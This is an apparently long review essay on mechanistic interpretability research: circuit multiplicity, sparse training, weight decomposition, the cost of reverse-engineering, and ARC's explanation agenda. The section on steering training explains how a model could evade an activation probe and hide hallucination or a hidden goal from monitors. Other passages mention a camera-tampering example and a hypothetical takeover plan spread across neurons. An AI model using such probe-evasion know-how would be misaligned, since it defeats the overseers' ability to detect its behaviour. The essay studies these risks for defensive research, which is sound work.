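### Several valid explanations of one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) counts all the explanations that pass the field's usual tests for a small network. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These methods give the same outputs through different intermediate steps, so at most one of them should describe what a given network does.

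Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this one network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of it. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations, in which every neuron stands for a logical step such as "A or B". The same neuron can represent different steps depending on the activation above which it counts as on. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when only B is, 0.6 when only A is, and 1.1 when both are. It represents "A or B" if it counts as on above 0.3, and "A and B" if it counts as on above 0.8. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that respond to interventions as each algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

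The problem was worse in larger networks, with the median number of interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical functions at once lowered the number, up to about four functions. The last few layers of a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These results show that the usual tests cannot find the one true explanation of a behaviour. They are less damaging to the programme than they appear, because the tests are very permissive. A circuit passes if it gets the right answers by itself, so adding a harmless connection to a valid circuit produces another valid circuit. The tests don't check whether the network fails without the circuit, which is what the completeness score measures. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from noise),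 so researchers have little chance to tell two explanations apart. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which might help. The evidence suggesting this is that the number of interpretations fell when networks learned several functions.

Méloux and colleagues don't think preferring the simplest circuit would solve the problem, because it seems arbitrary to reject an explanation for having one more node than another. They suggest stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for the whole network and justify whatever it leaves out. Alternatively, researchers could accept several explanations if each one predicts and controls the behaviour, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but predict the same results. Méloux and colleagues add that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show that it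 does. So far it hasn't disappeared, and Yavuz cites Chen and colleagues (2026), who found sparse, faithful circuits with different structures for the same task in large language models.

How much a second valid circuit matters depends on the claim being made. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If changing some activations makes a model refuse, that supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not support the claim that this is the refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Finding a second valid circuit would not undermine the weaker kind of claim, but it would refute a claim that the model has no other route to some behaviour.

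### Meaning in combinations

Even a unique and well-tested circuit might not be enough if what matters is how its parts combine. Hindustan Times reports Neel Nanda's worry that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Someone who had labelled both neurons correctly would see nothing wrong. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons already form about 47 billion pairs, so nobody can check every combination.

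A reasonable reply is that a combination can only affect the model's behaviour if some later part of the network responds to it, so someone who understood the connections would find the sock plan there. That is a reason to study circuits, but it also means that a list of neurons with clean meanings, which Goodfire's audits aim to produce, is not enough. Yavuz's experiments give a little evidence that combinations are often unremarkable. Only 22 of the 2,112 pairs of neurons he measured had a joint effect clearly different from the sum of their separate effects. But he mostly chose neurons with strong individual effects, and a dangerous combination could consist of neurons that do almost nothing alone.

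On the other hand, the role of some features in the Dallas graph did depend on context. One Texas feature responds to text about law and government in Texas. The law part is irrelevant to naming the capital, but it could be essential on another prompt. The feature's label is correct for both prompts, but a reader can't tell from it which part of the feature's meaning the network is using.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, half of them at Goodfire, try to avoid the problem by splitting up the weights, which are the same for every input, and not the activations. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple pieces,

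$$W \approx \sum_c U_cV_c^\top,$$

where piece $c$ measures how much of the direction $V_c$ is in the input and adds that amount of the direction $U_c$ to the output. A matrix has many such splits, for example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

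Suppose the inputs are always either $(3,0)$ or $(0,2)$. With the split in the middle, each input uses one piece, and deleting the other changes nothing. With the split on the right, each input needs both pieces. The method selects the middle split because the pieces must add up to the original weights and each input should need as few of them as possible.

It also strictly tests the pieces that an input supposedly doesn't need. Deleting any combination of them, wholly or partly, should leave the output intact, and during training an adversary searches for the combination whose deletion does the most damage. This addresses Nanda's worry more directly than testing parts one at a time, since pieces that can be deleted harmlessly on their own but not together should fail. The pieces that an input does need can still interact in ways that researchers have to work out, and the test covers only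 the kinds of text they run it on.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report a better trade-off than transcoders between using few pieces and reproducing the model's output. They also report that the pieces are about as interpretable as those from transcoders and less prone to splitting into needlessly narrow ones. The method also works on attention, which attribution graphs treat as fixed. For instance, it found two pieces that together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Many of the attention pieces spread over several heads. To test their understanding, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the intended effect. They have not yet shown that the method works on a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than 100 times larger.

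## Can networks be trained to have more readable features?

The methods so far look for readable parts in a finished network that nobody trained to have them. Researchers can also change the training so that it produces a network with cleaner parts. If this works, it matters less whether ordinary training produces them too. But the new networks are only useful if people are willing to run them, or if they resemble ordinary networks closely enough to help explain those.

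### Holding most weights at zero

In the best-known attempt, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while keeping nearly all the weights at exactly zero. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron has a weight from every number in the residual stream, so the network can easily spread a concept over many places. A neuron with only a few connections can't read a concept that is spread out, which pushes the network to keep each concept in one place.

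Training proceeds as usual, except that after every update the program keeps the largest entries of each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight still receives updates, and it becomes nonzero again if an update makes it large enough to be kept. The network starts dense, with no limit on nonzero weights, and the program raises the share of zeros over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also limit activations mildly, so that about a quarter are nonzero at each point.

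They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code, and pruned the model for each task to find the circuit responsible. Every node (a neuron, or a single channel that carries information into or out of a component) gets an adjustable number $\tau_i$. The node stays if $\tau_i$ is positive, and otherwise the program freezes it at its average activation. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers, while leaving the weights alone, to minimise

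$$\text{task loss} + c \times (\text{number of nodes kept}),$$

where $c$ sets how strongly to favour small circuits. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first layer read the opening mark. One of them, the detector, is positive for either kind of mark, and the other, the classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head then uses both. An attention head gives each earlier position $t$ a weight $\alpha_t$ and adds up what it finds there:

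$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{q k_t}}{\sum_s e^{q k_s}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t.$$

Here the key $k_t$ comes from the detector, the value $v_t$ comes from the classifier, and the query $q$ is effectively constant. For example, suppose the input is `print('hello world`, which has four tokens, and $q = 1$. At the opening quote mark the key is 6 and the value is −1, and both are 0 elsewhere. The quote mark then gets a weight of $e^6/(e^6+3) \approx 0.99$, so the output is about −0.99, and the negative sign makes the model close the string with a single quote mark.

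The neurons and channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope researchers could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. This looks much less likely for the other two circuits they studied by hand. One, which counts how deeply a list is nested, has six main channels with 283 connections, and the parts they left out of their description add another 1,217.

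In a comparison of a sparse model and a dense one that predicted code about equally well, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Part of this gap probably comes from how circuit size was measured. The main measure counts the nonzero weights between the nodes kept in the circuit, and in a dense model nearly all of those weights are nonzero.

Better evidence comes from testing predictions on inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. The nesting circuit detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far, so two open brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.025 over 80. The full model should therefore lose track of nesting in long lists, and it does. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

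### Can pruning invent a circuit?

Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on small models trained on simple stories. He measured circuit size by counting nodes instead of connections, and found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks and a weaker, less consistent advantage on the third. But he found that pruning can produce circuits that the full model does not use.

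In his clearest example, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". He pruned the model using only sentences where the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by looking up the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right on 89% of these sentences and on 81% of sentences where both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that reached a low loss produced a circuit that followed the second rule and failed almost completely on same-gender sentences.

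Pruning even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version with "he" and "she". Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. He deleted nodes by setting them to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but thinks that fixing them at their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have been more faithful. Someone who works on weight decomposition suggested in reply that an adversary should choose which of the unneeded nodes to delete, much as Bushnaq and colleagues do.

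Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test individual weights without pruning. They delete one weight, record where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short program that predicts those places. They then restore the weight only at the places the program predicts. A weight passes if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, on average over text not shown to the language model, and if restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%.

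In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed. The fairest comparison is between a sparse and a dense model of the same design trained on the same stories, where 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no simple description of when they matter.

### The link to ordinary models

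Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. One widely used chip does about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on anything else. The group doesn't expect this method ever to produce a leading model. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls the compute requirement "terrible" and says they accept the downside of having to train a new model in order to get clean circuits.

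The researchers therefore want to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. The training rewards accurate text prediction when the early layers of one model feed the late layers of the other. In a first test, they took the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark, worked out the change that turns "double" into "single", and sent that change across the bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to close with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers picked both cases by hand. The tests show that a feature can be translated between the models, but not that the dense model computes with it in the same way.

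In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with finished models instead of training new ones. They approximated a weight matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, $W \approx AB$, so that each intermediate unit reads from a few places and writes to a few. At the same accuracy, this took less than 1% of the data that transcoders needed and produced circuits with fewer connections. They tested the method on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one matrix in that model. They replaced every attention and neuron matrix only in GPT-2 small, and doing so required further training. They measured the size of the circuits, which is easier to measure than whether people can read them.

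### Limiting activations instead

An older idea is to leave the weights alone and make fewer neurons active at once. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the usual nonlinear function with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

Strongly active neurons now suppress the others in their layer. If four neurons have inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the outputs are about 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If all four inputs are 4, each output is only 1. This favors representing a concept with one strongly active neuron. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, the change increased the share of neurons that respond to one understandable concept, and the model predicted text as well as before.

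But as Elhage and colleagues themselves pointed out, the unwanted responses may have become weaker without going away. A neuron that used to respond to both citations and Korean might now activate at 3.48 for citations and 0.04 for Korean. Its strongest examples would show only citations, but a later layer could still use the 0.04 by multiplying it by a large weight.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) closes this loophole by setting the weaker activations to exactly zero. Its small model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each layer and lets only eight be active on any token. A language model's descriptions of 100 random neurons correctly predicted whether a passage would activate the neuron 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for chance. A dense model with as many neurons reached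 only 66.7%, so the limit on activations accounted for most of the improvement. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model that matched it at predicting text.

For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability the model gave its prediction, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Because the model's real parts are known, Korznikov and colleagues could also test how well the standard tools recover them. They gave a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder the correct number of items and the correct sparsity. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output direction and the closest one found was 0.71 for the transcoder but only 0.47 for the autoencoder, which is poor given such unusually favourable conditions.

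*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou et al., 2026) applies the idea to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model has something like a sparse autoencoder before each layer of neurons, and the neurons receive only its output. Storing a large dictionary for every layer would take too much memory, so the program uses a fixed rule to compute each item's direction from its index number. The model needed 6.7 times as many training tokens as a dense model of similar ability, and each token took about 1.2 times as long. Training therefore took about eight times as much compute as for the dense model, and for a smaller model the ratio was about 14.

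In this design, the neurons receive only the dictionary's items, so those items must be what they use. Mack and colleagues also needed fewer edits to change the model's answers than with autoencoders trained on dense models, and they found almost no feature absorption. But the items were harder for a language model to describe, scoring 0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of autoencoder.

### An image classifier with five features per class

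Image classifiers can have a stricter design because they only choose from a fixed list of classes. In the models that Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) study in *MonoQPM*, the score for each class is the unweighted sum of at most five features. To build one, they train an ordinary network, use optimisation to choose a small set of features and assign them to classes, and then fine-tune the network with the assignments fixed. One can explain why the model chose "Western Gull" by pointing to at most five features.

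Even so, some features had several meanings. In a model trained on both birds and cars, a feature could contribute to both bird and car classes, so a photo of a car could raise the score for a gull. Norrenbrock and colleagues noticed that different groups of earlier neurons were active for birds and for cars. They grouped the images by those patterns and split the feature accordingly, which separated birds from cars perfectly in every such feature.

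They also measured whether the split helps with prediction. Instead of one answer, a classifier can give a list of classes that is guaranteed to contain the right one a chosen share of the time, and a shorter list is more useful. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, the lists for 88% coverage were about a third shorter than the same model's lists before the split. This figure does not compare the model with an ordinary classifier. Only the final step is readable, and the layers that compute the features are still an ordinary network.

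### What readability costs

| Approach | What becomes easier to read | Largest model | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Neurons, channels and their connections | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Sparse Transformer | Neurons | Five layers, children's stories | 8 times as many neurons |
| Parity bottleneck | Inputs to each layer of neurons | 1.3 billion parameters | 8 to 14 times the training compute |
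| Steerling-8B | A module for labelled concepts | 8 billion parameters | Scores within about 10% of similar models |

The last row, from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), looks by far the most favorable, because the models used for comparison took 2 to 16 times more compute. But Steerling's developers label concepts in the training data and build a place for them into the model, so its readable parts are largely ones that people chose beforehand. This doesn't tell us whether the rest of its computation is readable. *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), Guide Labs' account of its own interpretable models, reports that larger ones separate concepts more cleanly, contrary to what most people expect. Gao and colleagues saw something similar when they enlarged their sparse models while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed.

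Theory leaves this question open, but these experiments show that networks with much more readable parts exist for simple code and stories, and that gradient descent can find them if training restricts what the network may do. Failing to find readable parts in an ordinary network therefore doesn't show that the task has no readable solution. But the restriction has had a drawback in every case, so little pushes ordinary training toward such solutions.

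Nobody knows how much overhead this kind of training would add for a leading model. Mack and colleagues' token overhead fell from 9.4 to 6.7 times as their models grew, but two points are too few to extrapolate from. Nor is it clear whether the benefit carries over to harder tasks. Commenting on Leo Gao's 2025 Alignment Forum post about his team's sparse training, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description, in which case sparse training would produce enormous circuits.

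### Using interpretability to steer training

Goodfire wants to influence what an ordinary network learns, without restricting its structure. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, proposes to look at what each training example would teach the model and then choose which parts of the lesson to keep. A simple way to look is to score every item $i$ in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by

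$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(t)\,\langle d_i, g_t\rangle,$$

where $f_i(t)$ is the item's activation at position $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens, $d_i$ is its direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient there. A large score means that training on this text would noticeably strengthen or weaken the item.

Goodfire gives the example of arithmetic texts written in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate, and both effects show up in its scores. Removing the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't prevent the second effect, because training still rewards pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire reports that other algorithms do work and groups them under the principle of "not fighting backprop", meaning that they don't push against what the model is learning through gradient descent.

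The main objection is that a measurement can stop working once training optimises against it. Suppose a probe measures hallucination (a model making things up) by the strength of activations along the direction (1, 0), and training penalises high readings. The model can stop making things up, or it can represent the same behaviour along (0, 1), where the probe reads zero. If the second change is easier, training produces a model that still hallucinates, but the probe no longer detects it. Similarly, optimising for small circuits in Drori's pruning experiments gave explanations that looked good but were wrong.

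Goodfire agrees that naive versions fail in this way, so it runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model and uses the reading only as a reward for the text that the model in training writes. The model in training gains nothing by changing its own activations, because the probe doesn't read them. Goodfire reports that this method reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

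This is a good reply for hallucinations, though the evidence comes from the company that proposes the method. A model could still learn to write text that the frozen copy misreads. Researchers can catch this for hallucinations by checking the facts, but they have no independent check for a hidden goal, where they would most want to rely on the probe.

A broader version of the objection is that using interpretability in training makes it less useful for testing the finished model, as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested using it. Goodfire suggests using faster tools such as autoencoders during training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for the test. It concedes that this is hypothetical so far, and that the two sets of tools may share assumptions and so miss the same things. Developers would also have to avoid changing the training each time a model fails the final test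 and retrying until one passes, because that optimises against the test too, only more slowly.

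## Does reverse-engineering stay affordable as networks grow?

Networks trained to be interpretable are still small and require a lot of compute, so understanding a leading model means reverse-engineering a network that was trained in the ordinary way. Most of the field's detailed successes concern networks with a few hundred neurons, or a few dozen neurons in a larger network, while the largest models have more than a trillion weights. Whether reverse-engineering remains feasible at that scale depends on how fast the work needed to explain a network grows with its size.

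### The complex-systems objection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reverse-engineering becomes impractical as networks grow. Their premise is that a neural network is a complex system, with countless weak nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components. Scientists rarely understand such systems by starting from their smallest parts. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contributions of single neurons.

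The comparison with weather is weaker than it looks because it assumes that individual neurons have no important roles, which is the point in dispute. Air molecules are nearly interchangeable, so averages such as temperature describe them well. If training gives neurons separate roles, averaging over them would lose most of what matters. Researchers can also read every weight and activation in a network, whereas meteorologists can't measure every molecule. *The Beauty of Something Grown* calls this access a big advantage over most natural sciences.

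Hendrycks and Hiscott offer as evidence that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation between components matters more than any one of them. But the redundant voting that Shilov and colleagues found suggests another reading, in which each removed part had a clear job that others could take over.

They next argue from size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be about a billion times shorter than the model, and if so short a description captured the model's abilities, nobody would need the model. This seems right, and it rules out explaining a whole network in a paragraph. But people who reverse-engineer an operating system write a large reference work and consult it a page at a time. Whether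 reverse-engineering a network stays feasible then depends on how many pages the network needs and whether a reader can understand one page without most of the others.

The hardest objection to answer is that any summary of a model loses edge cases. Much of a model's complexity handles unusual situations where no simple rule works, and risks often arise there. Evidence on sparse autoencoders supports this objection, since they recover rare features worst. A longer summary would omit less but would still omit something, so anyone defending tractability needs a way to limit how much the omissions can matter.

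Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott point to over a decade of disappointing methods. A 2020 study tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a classifier, and found that they barely changed when some of the classifier's layers were replaced with random values. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in what activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished on another dataset. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, DeepMind researchers took months to find a group of components that the model used for one task, and those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

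These failures don't all count equally against reverse-engineering. Saliency maps describe inputs and are not meant to recover a network's procedure. The BERT result shows that researchers must test a neuron's label on data they did not use to write it. The Chinchilla result is the most relevant to how much work reverse-engineering takes, but methods such as the one Arora and colleagues used now pick out the important neurons automatically, so finding a candidate circuit no longer takes months. The fragility remains, though, since the neurons that Yavuz picked for one question had little effect on others.

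Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down instead, by finding patterns of activity across many neurons that correlate with a trait such as honesty, and then adjusting those patterns. This avoids having to explain the network's individual parts, but it leaves open what else the network might be doing.

### Finding the smallest circuit

Complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, makes this worry more precise. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network contains a circuit, within a given limit on the number of neurons, that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. An algorithm that solved this problem quickly for every network would also quickly solve thousands of other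 problems for which no one knows a fast method. Most experts believe that no such method exists, although this is unproved.

Their proof turns a puzzle about friendships into a network. Take five people, among whom Ann, Ben and Cal are all friends with each other, Cal is friends with Dee, and Dee with Eve. To find out whether any three people are all mutual friends, build a network with four layers:

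- one input neuron, which is always 1
- a neuron for each person, which copies the input
- a neuron for each friendship, which adds up its two people and subtracts 1, so that it is active only if both are in the circuit
- an output neuron, which adds up the friendships, subtracts 2, and gives 1 if the result is positive.

The full network has five friendships, so the sum is 3 and the output is 1. A smaller circuit gives the same output only if it keeps at least three friendships and the people in them. Ann, Ben and Cal are all friends, so a circuit for them needs eight neurons: three for the people, three for the friendships, the input and the output. If Ann and Cal were not friends, any three friendships would involve at least four people, and the circuit would need nine neurons. So an eight-neuron circuit exists exactly when three people are all friends with each other.

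A computer can check every trio of people, but the same construction works for groups of any size, and there are about $10^{57}$ ways to choose 30 people out of 1,000. The network has only four layers and every weight is 0 or 1, so shallow networks with simple weights are no easier. The problem is hard because a network with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ possible circuits. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that many problems of this kind have no fast algorithm that reliably comes close to the best answer, and that matching the network on every possible input is harder still.

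Less demanding searches can take little computation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four senses in which a circuit can be minimal, using an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute $A = x_2$, $B = C = x_1$, $D = E = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $F = 0$, where $\oplus$ is XOR. The output is the XOR of all six, which always equals $x_2$ because $B$ cancels $C$ and $D$ cancels $E$.

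| Kind of circuit | Example | Checks for a million components |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal: removing some particular component breaks it | A, B, C, D, E | About 20 |
| Locally minimal: removing any single component breaks it | A, B, C | Up to about a trillion |
| Subset-minimal: removing any group of components breaks it | B, D | The same, if adding components never breaks a working circuit |
| Smallest possible | A | No fast method for all networks |

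A quasi-minimal circuit takes little compute to find because a program can locate the breaking point by binary search. But it explains little, because it may contain any number of unnecessary components. Even a locally minimal circuit can mislead. For example, a circuit with components A, B and C may break if any one of them is removed, but still work if B and C are removed together.

The usual reply to these results is that trained networks are not worst cases. Someone built the friendship network by hand to hide an arbitrary puzzle, whereas gradient descent builds a network through small changes that each lower the loss. The theory of staircases suggests that gradient descent has trouble learning functions with no useful intermediate steps, which are probably also the functions whose circuits would be hardest to find. In one encouraging experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues needed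 only gradients to find about 200 neurons that nearly reproduced the model's grammar.

This is a good reason to doubt that the worst case is typical, but it doesn't prove that trained networks are easy to reverse-engineer. Adolfi and colleagues also point out that if a network does the same thing in several redundant ways, simple methods will find a circuit more easily because there are more to find, but each circuit is then a competing explanation. Méloux and colleagues, for example, found 85 perfect circuits in a tiny network for XOR. Redundancy may make it easy to find one working circuit while leaving it hard to find out everything the network does.

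### Explanations learned alongside the network

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has a more ambitious argument from learnability. If training can find a network in small steps, perhaps a similar search can find its explanation in small steps at the same time. He set this out in Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*

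Christiano uses "explanation" to mean a formal argument that a computer can check. The argument starts from the weights and derives some regularity in the network's behaviour, such as the tendency of the words "happy" and "smile" to occur together. If ARC can define such arguments precisely, finding one becomes a search with a measurable goal, like training itself. Christiano hopes that the argument for a model with 175 billion parameters would need at most 175 billion parameters.

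An explanation is much easier to find through small updates during training than all at once afterwards. Suppose each training step tries random changes to the weights until one lowers the loss, and that about one change in a million works. If the matching update to the explanation is no larger, finding it takes about another million tries, so explaining the network roughly doubles the total compute. Waiting for 1,000 steps and then guessing the whole explanation would mean searching about $10^{6000}$ possibilities. Christiano thinks the argument probably extends from this kind of search to gradient descent, which is harder to analyse.

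Christiano also gives a case where the simple version fails. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, which take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Some of its patterns, such as gliders, which travel across the grid, can make distant cells switch on together more often than chance. Explaining such a correlation might require describing a pattern of 250 cells, so the explanation can be larger than the system it explains. Christiano answers that a pattern can only cause a large correlation if it often arises by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find it too. The limit then depends on how much computation it takes to find and run the model, not on the model's size.

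It is a conjecture that this always works. In the original essay, Christiano had no strong argument for it in the worst case and no convincing counterexample. He was more worried about the related problem of telling apart two different causes of the same behaviour. For example, a model might predict that a camera will show a smiling face because a person is standing there, or because someone will tamper with the camera. Similarly, a simple test for prime numbers accepts every prime, but it also accepts a few other numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), for a different reason. ARC wanted to know whether a program could mechanically turn such a test into one that rejects these other numbers. If no efficient method can tell such cases apart, better explanations would be out of reach, and even perfectly labelled examples would not teach a model to report which case it is in.

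In 2026 Christiano restated the plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be true, is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle". For example, people can estimate how often a random 100-digit number is prime (about once in 230) without testing any, but nobody can work out from GPT-5.6's weights how often it will solve a given type of mathematics problem. The second bet is that explaining something is not much harder than finding it. Christiano puts the odds of this at "still less than 50-50", and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

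He takes some encouragement from the history of mathematics, where people have found and then explained thousands of patterns by hand. This may be less encouraging than it sounds, since mathematicians tend to work on patterns they have some hope of explaining, while gradient descent doesn't select for patterns people can explain.

Even if ARC's agenda succeeds, Christiano expects its explanations to be much too large for a human to understand. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the target as a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters for a network with a trillion parameters. A very specific question that takes $n$ bits to state might need another $n$ bits of advice. Christiano thinks this makes the goal easier, because finding any explanation should be easier than finding one that people can follow. ARC's plan therefore doesn't depend on people recognising a network's parts,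 and could work even if networks are full of alien concepts.

### Does understanding compound?

Nick Cammarata predicts that scale helps people too. In an essay on clean neurons, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he argues that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and that each explanation constrains the others, as in a crossword. He concludes that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. On this view, someone looking for deception should map the whole network and then study the building blocks that contribute to deceptive behaviour, rather than search for a deception neuron.

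Explanations of different neurons could constrain each other. Ten input neurons with two possible meanings each allow 1,024 readings, but once someone has worked out what nine of them mean, only two readings are left. If this happened throughout a network, the work per neuron would fall as more neurons were explained.

The evidence for narrower neurons is that Qwen3-32B did better in his audits than the much smaller GPT-2 XL. But the two audits counted different units, and the models also differ in age, design and training data, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of size alone. His results for the far larger Kimi K3 resemble those for Qwen3-32B. The neurons may therefore stay about as clean as models grow past 32 billion parameters, which would be good news, but there is no sign that they keep getting cleaner. A better test would apply one audit to a family of models that differ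 only in size, such as the Pythia models. Hindustan Times also says it is too early to tell whether the approach will work on the millions of neurons in leading models.

There is even less evidence that understanding compounds. Cammarata reports it from experience and doesn't measure, for example, how long the thousandth neuron takes to explain compared with the tenth. The crossword comparison is also imperfect, because crossing letters must match exactly, while a description such as "pointed shapes" is compatible with many descriptions of the neurons around it, including wrong ones. An early mistake could therefore go unnoticed and lead to errors in later descriptions. Cammarata himself calls it "highly speculative" that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs.

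### Counting neurons, labels and pairs

If Cammarata is right that researchers should explain the whole network, the concern is how much work that would take in total, which can be roughly estimated.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and a residual stream 7,000 numbers wide. In many current designs, each neuron has three weights for each of those numbers, about 21,000 in all. If nearly all the weights belong to neurons, the model has about 50 million neurons. One label per neuron would be too few, since *NeuronScope* (2026), a system in which several AI agents work together to explain a neuron, split the average neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B into about five meanings. Suppose writing and testing a label takes 20,000 tokens at a dollar per million, or two cents, and checking a pair of neurons for a joint effect costs the same.

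| Model | Neurons | Labels | Cost of labels | Pairs of neurons | Cost of checking all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 1.5 million | $31,000 | 47 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1 million | 5.5 million | $110,000 | 605 billion | $12 billion |
| A trillion weights | 50 million | 250 million | $5 million | 1.25 quadrillion | $25 trillion |

People could not label the largest model by hand, because at ten minutes per label it would take about 21,000 years of full-time work. Labeling with AI looks affordable for a company that can train such a model, even if the true price is 100 times higher than estimated. The number of labels grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

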